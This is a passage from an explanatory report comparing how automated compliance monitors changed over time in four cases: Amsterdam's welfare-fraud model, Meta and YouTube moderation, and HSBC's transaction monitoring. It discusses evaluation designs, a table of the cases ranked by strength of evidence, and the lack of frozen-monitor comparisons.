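Stopping was reasonable, since a needless investigation can mean a home visit and a delayed payment for someone with little money. But it returned the work to caseworkers, who also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, according to the city's earlier analysis. The city could have raised the threshold and kept running the model on new applications without letting its scores affect anyone, as in the first test. That would have shown whether the reversal was real.

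Outsiders could check much of this because Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports the model and ran Lighthouse's tests on data that privacy law prevented the city from sharing. Lighthouse's *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the arrangement as the first of its kind, as far as Lighthouse knows. Lighthouse still had to trust the city's totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

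### How the cases compare

There seem to be no published randomised trials or staggered rollouts that compare an updated compliance monitor with a frozen one in banking, moderation or welfare. Meta could probably run such a comparison most easily, because it already labels random samples of views and removals. It would need the views to find violations that the current system missed and last year's would have caught, and the removals to find violations that the current system caught and last year's would have missed. Using only the views would make the current system look worse than it is, because they would not include posts it removed before anyone saw them.

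None of the four cases includes a frozen monitor, so drift can't be separated from other causes of a change. The strength of their evidence also varies, and the most impressive claim has the weakest published evidence. The table ranks the cases from strongest to weakest design.

| Case | What was compared, and by whom | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, 2021–2023 | The city's re-examined test cases, a live pilot and caseworkers' earlier record, with outside analysis | No clear improvement; the bias changed direction for unknown reasons |
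| Meta, 2024–2026 | Meta's own samples of removals and views, with changes in labelling partway through | A trade between errors for violent content in early 2025; nothing clear since |
| YouTube, 2020 | YouTube's counts of removals and appeals in two successive quarters | A deliberate trade: more wrongful removals, with an unknown reduction in missed violations |
| HSBC, since 2021 | HSBC's own figures for its old rules and its new model | Probably an improvement, of uncertain size |
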